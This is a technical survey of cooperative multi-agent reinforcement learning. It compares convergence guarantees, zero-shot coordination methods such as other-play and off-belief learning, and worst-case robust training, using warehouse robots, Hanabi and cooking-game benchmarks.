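In the experiment, both agents began by choosing A with probability 0.6. Suppose they split the remaining probability equally between B and C. With such a partner, A has an expected return of −5, B of −14 and C of −12, so A is the best reply for both agents, and it becomes even better as they choose it more often. Alternating updates, on which HATRPO and HAPPO are based, ended at (A, A). This raised the team's expected return from −8.2 to 5 and reached a Nash equilibrium, as the theorems guarantee, but the best joint action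 has a return of 20.

Monotonic improvement also does not give an operator a usable number. It guarantees that each training update leaves the joint policy at least as good as before, but an operator needs a reward guarantee of the form J(π) ≥ b, where b is a known value.

### Choosing in sequence and acting at once

In alternating updates, an agent looks for the best reply to what its partner does now. Suppose instead that the algorithm judges each of agent 1's actions by the best reply that agent 2 could then make. In ACPO's game, A is worth 5, B is worth 10 and C is worth 20, so agent 1 chooses C and agent 2 follows. The same holds for any payoff function:

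max over (a₁, a₂) of Q(a₁, a₂) = max over a₁ of [ max over a₂ of Q(a₁, a₂) ]

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2025) applies this identity to teams whose agents have partial views. Its planner chooses a decision rule for each agent, one agent at a time, before moving to the next time step. Each rule assigns an action to every local history the agent could have at that step. The agents still act simultaneously during execution, each on its own history.

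To compare the options, the planner keeps a probability for every combination of world state and joint history. It can calculate these before the robots move because it has a full model of the task and has chosen all the earlier rules. Peralez and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards and a finite horizon, every Dec-POMDP has an equivalent sequential version whose optimal solution is also optimal for the original. If a discounted task goes on indefinitely, the planner can plan for a finite number of steps and accept a small error. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and an acceptable error of 0.1, their formula gives a horizon of 44 steps.

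Choosing rules in sequence reduces the computation needed for one planning calculation from doubly exponential to polynomial, but the planner has to do more calculations because each time step now takes one decision per agent. Bernstein and colleagues' hardness result still applies to the whole problem, and the number of possible joint histories still grows exponentially with time. In Peralez and colleagues' experiments, the new approach did better than earlier near-optimal planners on standard test problems with two or more agents.

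ACPO uses the same sequential idea for learning. Its agents commit in a fixed order, and each takes into account the action probabilities of those before it, but not the actions they actually draw. When every agent sees the full state, each can calculate those probabilities from copies of the earlier agents' policies, so the agents don't have to communicate. ACPO proves that the improvement direction for the joint return then splits exactly into one term per agent. All the agents can update at the same time and together make a single step on the team's return. If the method uses tables instead of neural networks, a version of it converges to the best joint policy. In the game with three equilibria, it reached (C, C) from any starting point.

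Warehouse robots cannot calculate their teammates' action probabilities exactly, because these depend on what the teammates have seen. In ACPO, each robot instead predicts them from its own history with an additional network. The ACPO paper leaves a full extension to Dec-POMDPs for future work. With this approximation, ACPO made more deliveries than MAPPO and HAPPO in simulated warehouses with up to 12 robots, and its lead grew with the number of robots. Without the chained calculation of advantages, ACPO did about as well as MAPPO, so the extra predictions alone do not explain the lead. QMIX learned nothing useful in these warehouses, but it did better than ACPO in two of five StarCraft II tasks, so ACPO's stronger convergence theorem did not always mean better results.

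*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, addresses a problem with distillation, where a joint policy may rely on information that the separate agents will lack. Its method, MAGPO, trains a joint policy that chooses the agents' actions one after another, and uses it to guide exploration. MAGPO also keeps this joint policy aligned with the decentralised ones so that they can act on partial observations. Across 43 tasks in six environments, it consistently outperformed strong CTDE methods and matched or outperformed fully centralised ones. The paper reports a guarantee of monotonic improvement, the same type of guarantee as HATRPO's, but a return that never falls can still level off well below the best possible return.

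### What each result assumes

The table sets these results side by side, along with one for a basic method with a centralised critic that Amato describes.

| Result | What the agents see | Conditions on the method or task | Team | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTRAN (Son and colleagues) | Local histories | A factorisable task; scores that meet QTRAN's conditions exactly | One shared reward | The agents' own best actions form the best joint action |
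| QPLEX (Wang and colleagues) | Local histories | Networks that can approximate any function; weights based on the joint history | One shared reward | The method can represent every team estimate that satisfies IGM |
| Basic centralised critic (Amato) | Local histories | Suitable exploration, learning rates and function approximation | One shared reward; all agents learn together | Training converges to a local optimum |
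| HATRPO (Kuba and colleagues; *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) | Full state | Finitely many states and actions; a minimum probability for every action | One shared reward; agents update in turn | The return never falls, and training converges to a set of Nash equilibria |
| MAGPO (*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*) | Designed for partial observations | A sequential joint policy aligned with the decentralised policies | Agents that train with a shared guide | Monotonic improvement |
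| ACPO (*ACPO*) | Full state | Tables instead of neural networks | Agents that know the policies of those before them | Training converges to the best joint policy |
| Sequential planning (Peralez and colleagues) | Local histories | A known model; bounded rewards; a finite horizon | One planner that chooses every agent's rules | The sequential problem's optimal solution is also optimal for the team |

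No result in the table shows that neural-network agents with partial observations converge to the best joint policy. Peralez and colleagues come closest to the warehouse's information problem, but their planner needs a complete model. ACPO's optimality result covers learning, but only for agents that see everything.

### From the best return to the next action

Even if a team met every assumption and training found an optimal joint policy, an observer might still be unable to predict the team's actions, as in the lever game. The two robots that earn a reward by going the same way have two optimal joint policies, left-left and right-right, and theorems about the return apply equally to both.

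Under QPLEX's formula, if left and right both had a shortfall of 0 for both robots, left-right would also have a shortfall of 0 and would get the same estimate as the two best pairs. The network can avoid this by giving one matching pair a slightly lower estimate than the other. Since both pairs earn the same reward, it doesn't determine which one is lowered, so the choice depends on chance factors in training, such as the initial weights. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore produce teams with incompatible conventions, one going left and the other right, even though both satisfy IGM and earn the maximum reward.

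Convergence to a set of Nash equilibria gives even less information, because the equilibria may have different rewards. In ACPO's game, an observer who knew only that training had reached a deterministic equilibrium could rule out all the mismatches, but would not know whether to expect A, B or C, or a team reward of 5, 10 or 20.

None of the theorems gives a safety guarantee either, since they concern only the average return.

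### A fleet that trains and works as one unit

Supporters of joint training can reply that whether robots keep left or right matters only to outsiders. The operator of a single fleet doesn't need to know in advance which convention training will produce. After training, the operator can freeze the policies, observe which convention the robots follow, and add only robots that follow the same one. Each robot will then be compatible with every robot it meets.

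This reply is right about the team. If the operator keeps every policy fixed, the joint policy at deployment is the one that training produced. A team trained by value factorisation is normally deterministic, because each robot takes its highest-scoring action. Anyone with a copy of a robot's network and a record of its local history can therefore calculate its next action exactly. That amounts to a forecast guarantee, but only for someone who has both. A teammate may have a copy of the network, as in ACPO, but not the history, and a person standing in the aisle usually has neither.

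The operator can also test the frozen fleet as a whole. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 20 and that the simulator matches the warehouse. After 10,000 independent test runs, the operator can be 99 per cent confident, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the true average return is at most about 0.3 below the measured average. This gives the operator the number b that monotonic improvement doesn't provide, however the fleet was trained. Testing is less informative about rare events. If none of the 10,000 runs contained a collision, the operator could conclude with the same confidence only that collisions occur in fewer than about one run in 2,200.

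Robots in a fleet that is kept together still can't see the whole floor, so theorems that assume full observation don't apply to them. Any guarantee also depends on the operator keeping the fleet exactly as it was. When a robot breaks down, the remaining robots may never have trained or been tested without it. If its replacement comes from a separate training run, the joint policy is new, and the test results and the theorems' conclusions about the old policy no longer apply.

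## The view that agents must be trained for unfamiliar partners

Researchers who work on zero-shot coordination blame the training objective when a replacement robot from a separate training run can't work with the rest of a fleet. Ordinary joint training maximises the score of agents that learned together, so it never penalises a convention that only those agents use. The researchers argue that if a robot will have unfamiliar partners, its training should favour behaviour that works with them, even if this lowers the score with its own team.

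### How separate training runs reach different conventions

Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor and can pass only if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Early in training, each picks a side almost at random. If left comes up slightly more often, swerving left is slightly more likely to let them pass, so the algorithm makes it more likely in both robots, which increases its advantage. Eventually both always swerve left. A run with a different random seed can end with both always swerving right. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that robots from independent runs would crash into each other half the time.

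Most tasks involve many such choices. If two teams each settle ten independent two-way choices at random, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten. One mismatch can also lead to others. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a new partner takes the agent into situations that did not arise when it trained with its own team, and that neural networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs.

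The robots could instead slow down whenever they meet, which works with any partner but takes longer. Joint training gives them no reason to learn this, because swerving always works with their own teammates.

### The Cat and Dog game

A small game shows the same trade-off in exact numbers. Alice and Bob share one reward. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, but a wall hides it from Bob. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the pet, or bail out, which ends the game and earns 1 point. If she doesn't bail out, Bob either guesses the pet, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 1 point.

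The price of removing the wall can vary. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, set it at 3 in one version and 8 in another. With a price of 5, the team's returns are:

| Plan | Partner with the same convention | Partner with the opposite convention | Average over random conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses | 10 | −10 | 0 |
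| Alice removes the wall and Bob guesses | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alice bails out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The light being on can mean either cat or dog, so there are two possible conventions. A pair that trained together earns 10 every time. If Alice and Bob come from separate runs that each settled on a convention at random, they agree half the time and average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, which is less than they would earn by bailing out. Removing the wall reduces the reward by 5 but guarantees a correct guess, so the pair earns 5 whichever convention Bob learned.

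If Bob shares Alice's convention with probability p, using the light earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.75. In joint training p is effectively 1, because Alice only meets the Bob who learned with her. With a Bob from a separate run, p is one half.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, builds this uncertainty into training. It uses the symmetries of a task, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave every probability and reward unchanged. In the Cat and Dog game, swapping the labels "on" and "off" is a symmetry because it turns one convention for the light into the other without changing the rules.

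Ordinary training maximises the self-play score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

J_OP(π) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with equal probability for each, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. A convention for the light now has a value of 0, because half of the relabelled partners read the light the wrong way round. Removing the wall still has a value of 5, so other-play chooses it.

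Other-play can also favour an option that self-play would never choose. In a second version of their lever game, Hu and colleagues reduce the payoff of one of the ten levers from 1.0 to 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine levers still worth 1.0. If two separately trained agents each pick one of those nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that relabelling cannot exchange for another, so two other-play agents can both find it without having trained together. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with independently trained partners.

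Hanabi has five colours, and permuting them leaves the game unchanged. During training, each player sees the colours under its own random permutation, redrawn for every game. If one player tries to use a blue hint to mean "discard your first card", the partner may see a red hint in one game and a green one in the next, so the players never learn the private meaning. Hu and colleagues applied this method to SAD, whose agents had scored badly with one another. They also tested it with an extra task, in which the network learns to predict whether each card is playable, discardable or unknown.

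| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points while barely lowering the self-play score. Card prediction, which does not use symmetries, raised it by 15 points. It encourages agents to act on what the cards show, though it does not target private conventions directly. The cross-play scores also depended on the network. Under other-play, agents with the simplest architecture cooperated almost perfectly, and those with larger ones did less well. One agent had learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is as arbitrary as the old ones, but it treats all colours alike, so permuting the colours can't remove it.

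Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and did better with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score among agents trained the same way is weak evidence of how an agent will do with people.

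### What other-play guarantees

Hu and colleagues state their theoretical result in terms of learning rules, which take a task and produce a policy. Developers are in a meta-equilibrium when none of them can raise the expected return by being the only one to switch to a different learning rule. According to their proposition, if one developer uses other-play, the other's best rule is also other-play, and the meta-equilibrium in which both use it has the highest expected return.

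Developers who share no labels can't coordinate on one version of a policy, so each is equally likely to end up with any of its relabelled versions. The team's expected return is therefore the same as if two players each drew a version at random. Hu and colleagues prove that this return equals J_OP, the objective that other-play maximises.

This guarantee covers only partners whose developers adopted the same learning rule. In the lever game, an other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever and earns nothing with a self-play agent, which always pulls one of the others. The guarantee doesn't cover people either, so the evidence for human partners is the experiment with 20 players. The algorithm also requires a list of the task's symmetries in advance.

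Even when every condition holds, the result is about the average return, and the best achievable average may be low. With ten identical levers, other-play can't improve on the average of 0.1 that strangers earn by picking at random. Neither player can predict the other's lever, so a meta-equilibrium doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour.

### When several policies are equally good

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that other-play has only one best policy, or at least that all its best policies are compatible. They used a game with two levers and two rounds to show that this assumption can be false. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

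Without labels, both players have to choose at random in the first round, which earns 0 on average. If they fail to match, they choose at random again and earn another 0 on average. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their lever or both switching. Either plan then earns 1, and the players match in the first round half the time, so each plan has an expected return of ½ × 1 = 0.5 and other-play ranks them equally. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a match, and their expected return is −0.5.

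In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, some runs of other-play learned one plan and some learned the other. The researchers suggest that the same flaw may partly explain why the basic version of other-play scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

To repair the theory, Treutlein and colleagues define the label-free coordination problem. Each developer receives the same task under randomly chosen labels, trains a whole team on it, and keeps only the agent for its own position. The problem is to find the learning algorithm that gives the highest average return when every developer uses it. They prove that other-play solves this problem if it also has a tie-breaking rule, a function that ranks the equally good policies in the same order whatever their labels. They also prove that no developer gains by being the only one to use a different algorithm. In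 the two-round game, the optimal average return is 0.5.

Their implementation trains up to 32 policies and scores each with a randomly initialised neural network. All developers use the same network, so they all prefer the same plan, and cross-play returns came close to the optimum. But the scores are arbitrary, so developers who agree on a random network in advance have agreed on a convention, as robot manufacturers would if they decided that all robots keep left. Treutlein and colleagues accept that this may be workable when a central authority can recommend a tie-breaking rule for many tasks at once. But they conclude that the label-free problem does not capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination, because its best solution depends on the kind of arbitrary agreement that the field set out to avoid.

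Treutlein and colleagues propose a different version of the problem, in which developers may agree on high-level ideas but not on random seeds, parameters or code. A preference for simple plans might then lead all the developers to train their agents to repeat a lever that worked. As Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has drawn a precise line between an idea and an implementation detail, so this version has no formal definition or optimality theorem.

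### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, a 2021 method by several of the same researchers, removes conventions without needing a list of symmetries. During training, the agent interprets all past actions, including its partner's, as if they came from a fixed starting policy, usually one that acts at random. It assumes that all future actions will come from the policy it is learning.

In the Cat and Dog game, from the work on this method, Bob sees the light and assumes that Alice switched it at random, so he learns nothing about the pet from it. A guess is worth 0 points on average and bailing out is worth 1, so he bails out. Alice learns that signalling leads to 1 point and removing the wall to 5, so she removes the wall. She would still remove it if doing so took 8 points off the 10 for a correct guess, because the remaining 2 points are more than 1.

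In games where players take turns, the result of training with this approach depends little on chance. The interpretation of past actions is fixed from the start, so the best actions can be worked out backwards from the last move, and there is only one solution apart from exact ties. Agents that ignore everything their partners' choices imply would play Hanabi poorly, so the method repeats the procedure, using the policy from one level as the starting policy for the next. Agents at each later level can then draw inferences from the sensible actions of the level before. Developers still have to agree on the starting policy and the number of levels.

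Forkel and colleagues trained their own version to the sixth level in two-player Hanabi. It averaged 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play, so changing partners barely lowered its score. A single training run took more than 240 hours on one processor.

### Keeping policies random during training

Forkel and colleagues' main result is that a much simpler change can also make separate runs agree. Many learning algorithms add a small bonus for the entropy of an agent's choices, so that it keeps exploring. The weight of this bonus is the entropy coefficient α. When training with the bonus comes to rest, the probability of each action satisfies

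π(a | h) ∝ exp( Q(h, a) / α )

where Q(h, a) is the return that the agent expects from action a after local history h. A larger α makes the agent respond less strongly to differences in return.

This weakens the feedback that produces conventions. Suppose the two robots in the corridor earn 1 for swerving to the same side and 0 otherwise, and one of them goes left with probability 0.6. The other robot then expects to earn 0.6 by going left and 0.4 by going right. With α = 0.1, the formula gives this second robot a probability of 0.88 of going left, so the preference for left grows. With α = 1, the probability is 0.55, so the preference shrinks, and both robots end up going left with probability exactly one half.

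The theorem is that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α, above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy treats relabelled versions of a situation alike, so agents from different runs have equal self-play and cross-play returns. The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every local history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for ordinary training, with finite steps and noisy estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding an error in its proof, though they still believe it is true.

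Agents can be perfectly compatible and still do badly. The robots with α = 1 collide half the time with every partner, including their own teammates. To recover some of the lost return, Forkel and colleagues make each trained agent always take its most probable action. In the Cat and Dog game where removing the wall reduces the return by 3, Alice then removes it for a return of 7, which is the best plan available to strangers.

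The method fails when removing the wall deducts 8 points. Training above the threshold keeps Bob's choices so random that he may guess wrongly even after seeing the pet. If all his mistakes are wrong guesses, he must be right more than 95 per cent of the time for Alice to score more by removing the wall than by bailing out, compared with 70 per cent when the deduction is 3 points. So Alice learns to bail out for 1 point, although removing the wall could have earned 2.

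Hanabi turned out to suit the method well. Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent updates its own policy, and compared a low entropy coefficient of 0.01 with a coefficient of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players. They trained four or five teams for each setting:

| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
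|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

These scores are benchmark averages from neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. All the partners were also trained with the same algorithm and settings, so we can't infer from the scores how the agents would play with people or with other algorithms. But the scores do show that when agents from separately trained Hanabi teams failed to play well together, much of the failure came from an ordinary training setting.

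The result doesn't hold for every task. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals in a shared kitchen, cross-play scores in some kitchens kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.5, at least five times what earlier work used. In the Yokai environment, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

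### Training with many different partners

Other-play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training try to make all developers arrive at compatible policies. Population training makes no such demand on the partner. The developer builds a pool of K partners, keeps their policies fixed, and trains one agent to maximise its average return with them:

(1/K) Σ J(π, partner k)

The hope is that a pool with enough variety will include someone similar to whoever the agent meets later.

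The two approaches can recommend opposite actions. Treutlein and colleagues consider an agent trained with a pool of self-play partners in the game with the 0.9 lever. Every partner pulls one of the nine better levers, so the agent learns to do the same and earns about 0.11, whereas the 0.9 lever would earn it nothing. With other-play partners, only the 0.9 lever earns anything. The right action depends on the partners, so the developer needs some idea of how future partners learned.

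The evidence for population training consists of benchmark averages, and results vary with the task and the pool of training partners. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores. Fictitious co-play, a common method, fills the pool with self-play agents from different runs and copies saved earlier in their training, which represent weaker players. A large pool of this kind may still contain few ways to divide the work.

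In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied partners by picking a state from earlier play and training partners that lose reward for coming near it, so that they have to find another way to do the task. The method gradually stops picking states that the task depends on, such as those in which a cook picks up a plate. The agent trains on the normal reward, with copies of itself in some episodes and these partners in others.

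One test used four agents that start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the destinations, all equally good. Over ten training runs, these were the average returns:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 990.0 | 77.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987.0 | 236.3 |
| State blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 |

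In an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit, state blocking scored 168 in cross-play, compared with 107 for fictitious co-play and 32 for IPPO. Without the specially trained partners its score fell to 38, so they account for most of the gain. This test is easier than playing with an inflexible stranger, because cross-play here pairs state-blocking agents with one another and both have learned to be flexible. In an experiment that Kang and colleagues ran with 40 people, who had no such training, state blocking gave the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

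A more varied pool of partners does not ensure that the agent learns to tell them apart. Ni and colleagues show this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, which earns him 1 point if he is right and loses him 1 if he is wrong, or bail out for 0. He then learns the true number.

If Alice's convention is random, a Bob who sticks to one convention is right a quarter of the time and loses 8 points on average over the game. A Bob who bails out the first time he sees each signal, and remembers what it meant, earns about 12 points. When the pool was large, the agent that Ni and colleagues trained with all of it settled on one general policy for all partners instead of learning to adapt to each.

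They therefore sort the pool into groups whose members cooperate well with one another, train a specialist for each group, and choose between the specialists during play by inferring what the partner intends. In the signalling game, this method did about as well as a single agent when the pool was small, and better as the pool grew. The method requires the partner to stay recognisable, and partners that learn during play raise further difficulties.

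### Partners that are out of view

The test environments for state blocking are fully observable, unlike the warehouse, where a robot usually can't see its partner. Hanabi hides cards, but every player sees every move. OvercookedV2, a 2025 version of the cooking game, limits how far the cooks can see and gives them different information about the task. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods deal only implicitly with a partner who moves out of sight.

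Seeing only part of the environment causes problems for an agent in both training and play. In training, partners with different habits can look the same in one agent's records because the agent didn't see the moments when they behaved differently. A model that learns to generate practice partners from those records then produces too little variety. During play, the agent has to act without knowing where its partner is or what its partner is doing.

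Yang and colleagues' method, PIP, deals with each problem separately. To improve the practice partners, it first trains a model on everything either agent could observe, then trains a second model to draw the same distinctions from one agent's observations alone. To help the agent during play, it adds networks that use the agent's own history to estimate where the partner is now, where it is going and what it is likely to do. These networks learn from records of the partner's true position and actions during training, but the agent has only its own observations at deployment, so PIP is itself a form of CTDE.

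The main tests used Burrito, a cooking task in which each agent saw only the seven-by-seven square of cells around it. Yang and colleagues paired each trained agent with 12 partners not used in its training. In an open kitchen, PIP averaged 249.0, compared with 165.5 for the best earlier method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 125.8 and 77.3. In a kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish alone, they were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

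In tests on the open kitchen, the two parts of PIP worked best together. The baseline scored 163.3. Better practice partners alone raised the score to 181.6, the prediction networks alone raised it to 183.1, and both together raised it to 249.0. When Yang and colleagues switched off the predictions in a trained agent, its score fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view.

Sixty-six people also played with PIP and two earlier methods. They earned the most with PIP and rated it the most predictable. The rating reflects their impressions after playing and doesn't measure how often they could predict the agent's next action.

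### Good averages and bad partners

An average score over 12 partners can hide a complete failure with one of them. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) also reports the score with the worst partner. In its method, a language model describes different styles of play, such as that of a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and then writes a program that plays in each style. The researchers train an agent with these programs, then test it with scripted partners that they wrote separately.

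In Overcooked, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 0 with their worst partner. Most of their training partners had fetched the onions, so the agents never learned to do it themselves and delivered nothing with a partner who left the onions to them. The best earlier method, which adds partners that cooperate badly with the rest of the pool, scored 11.2. POPGEN averaged 31.2, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so an operator could not rely on any one run to produce a dependable agent. Variety helped, since every run with only one or two styles in the pool produced an agent that failed with at least one partner, while larger pools raised the average worst-partner score to as much as 39.

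POPGEN trains more often with partners that are difficult for the agent, but the standard objective of population training is still the average score across partners. Under this objective, an agent that scores 40 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth, an average of 36, ranks above an agent that scores 35 with all ten.

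## The view that agents should be trained for the worst case

An operator who worries about the worst partner can make that partner's score the training objective. The agent that scores 35 with all ten partners then ranks above the one that fails with the tenth. To apply the idea generally, a developer specifies in advance an uncertainty set U of environments or partner behaviours that may occur at deployment. Training then looks for the joint policy whose lowest return over the set is as high as possible:

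max over π of [ min over u in U of J(π, u) ]

If training succeeds, the team's expected return is at least the inner minimum, b, for every change in the set. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely each change is.

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, give an example with two agents, two actions each and two possible environments. Up to a constant factor, the team's returns are:

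| Joint action | First environment | Second environment | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A team that always plays (2, 1) has the best average if the environments are equally likely, but it may earn only 0.6. A team that always plays (1, 1) earns 0.7 in either environment, so it ranks higher under the worst-case objective. It would still rank higher if the first environment had a probability of 99 per cent, even though (2, 1) would then earn 0.996 on average.

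### Uncertain environments and uncertain teammates

A warehouse floor may be more slippery than the simulated one. That changes where a robot ends up after an action, but the floor doesn't respond to how the robots train. A teammate's policy, however, can change as the teammate learns. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats risk from the environment separately from risk from other agents' policies.

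A guarantee for one kind of uncertainty does not cover the other. Robots trained for slippery floors have no guaranteed return when a teammate stops in the middle of a corridor, unless the uncertainty set also includes that behaviour.

### Robust value factorisation

Value factorisation normally relies on the individual-global-max condition (IGM), under which the agents' own best actions form the best joint action. Qu and colleagues adapt this condition to changes in the environment by requiring the agents' own best actions to form the joint action with the highest worst-case value.

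Letting each agent prepare for its own worst case does not achieve this. In the example, these individual scores add up exactly to the team's return in each environment:

| Agent and action | First environment | Second environment | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

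If the agents choose by the minimums, agent 1 picks action 2 and agent 2 picks action 1. The joint action (2, 1) can earn as little as 0.6. The minimums are misleading because they come from different environments, and the team can only be in one at a time.

Qu and colleagues solve this by taking every agent's scores from the same worst-case environment. Their theorem requires that suitable individual scores exist in every environment in the set. It also requires the set to be rectangular, meaning that the worst transition can be chosen separately for each joint history and joint action. To be rectangular, the set in the example must also contain an environment where (1, 2) earns 0.4 and (2, 1) earns 0.6. That environment is the worst one for all four joint actions, and scores that satisfy IGM there lead the agents to (1, 1) or (2, 2).

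However, the theorem is worded too loosely, because it allows any environment that is worst for the team's best robust joint action. Here that action is (1, 1), which earns 0.7 in every environment, so the first environment qualifies. But agents whose scores satisfy IGM in that environment choose (2, 1) again. The conclusion holds if the agents use the environment that is worst for every joint action.

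The form of the team estimate can also affect which action the agents choose. VDN, which adds the agents' scores, can represent both original environments exactly. It cannot represent the combined worst case, because 0.7 + 0.7 differs from 0.4 + 0.6. If it fits all four values equally closely, it gives (2, 1) the highest estimate, so a robust version of VDN could still choose the riskier action.

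A further theorem provides the reward guarantee by showing that, if the deployment environment belongs to the set, the robust value of a joint action is never higher than its value in that environment. Qu and colleagues assume throughout that the agents' pooled observations reveal the full state, even if each agent sees only part of it. This assumption fails in a warehouse, where much of the floor is hidden from all the agents.

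One of their uncertainty sets, called contamination, assumes that at every step there is a probability ρ that anything at all happens next. If the worst possibility is a state from which the team earns nothing more, the training target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) × (expected value of the next situation)

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891, so preparing for the worst case means giving later rewards less weight. The other set allows any distribution of next states within a total-variation distance ρ of the simulator's, which means that at most a share ρ of the probability has moved.

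They tested both sets on simulated heating and cooling of buildings. The agents trained under one set of conditions and then worked in a different season, or in a different season and climate. These are the average normalised returns over five training runs:

| Training | New season: VDN | New season: QMIX | New season: QTRAN | New season and climate: VDN | New season and climate: QMIX | New season and climate: QTRAN |
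|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Earlier robust method | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |

The total-variation set improved the average in all six comparisons. The gain under the larger change was 43 per cent for VDN but only 9 per cent for QMIX, which is less than one standard error. The earlier robust method, which considers only the worst of several training environments, did worse than ordinary training in five of the six. Robust training sometimes raised returns even in the original environment.

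In a StarCraft II scenario, the experimenters added noise to what the agents saw of the enemy's position. A small ρ raised the win rate, but a large ρ made the agents too cautious and the benefit disappeared.

### Teammates that may be faulty or hostile

In a Byzantine failure, a team member may do anything, and the others don't know which member has failed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, model this as a game in which each agent is randomly assigned a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial, at the start of an episode. An adversarial agent's actions come from a policy designed to do the most harm. The agents train with shared information, as in other CTDE methods, but at deployment they don't know one another's types.

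One way to train for this is to fix the probability of each type in advance and find the policy with the best average performance over types, assuming the worst behaviour from any adversary. This policy is a compromise between cooperating with healthy teammates and defending against hostile ones. Li and colleagues instead make each agent's policy depend on a belief about its teammates' types, which the agent updates using Bayes' rule.

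Suppose a robot gives its teammate a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. A healthy teammate gives way 95 per cent of the time and a faulty one 20 per cent. If the teammate fails to give way once, the probability that it is faulty rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

After a second failure it is 0.97. The robot can cooperate closely at first and keep its distance only once the evidence justifies it.

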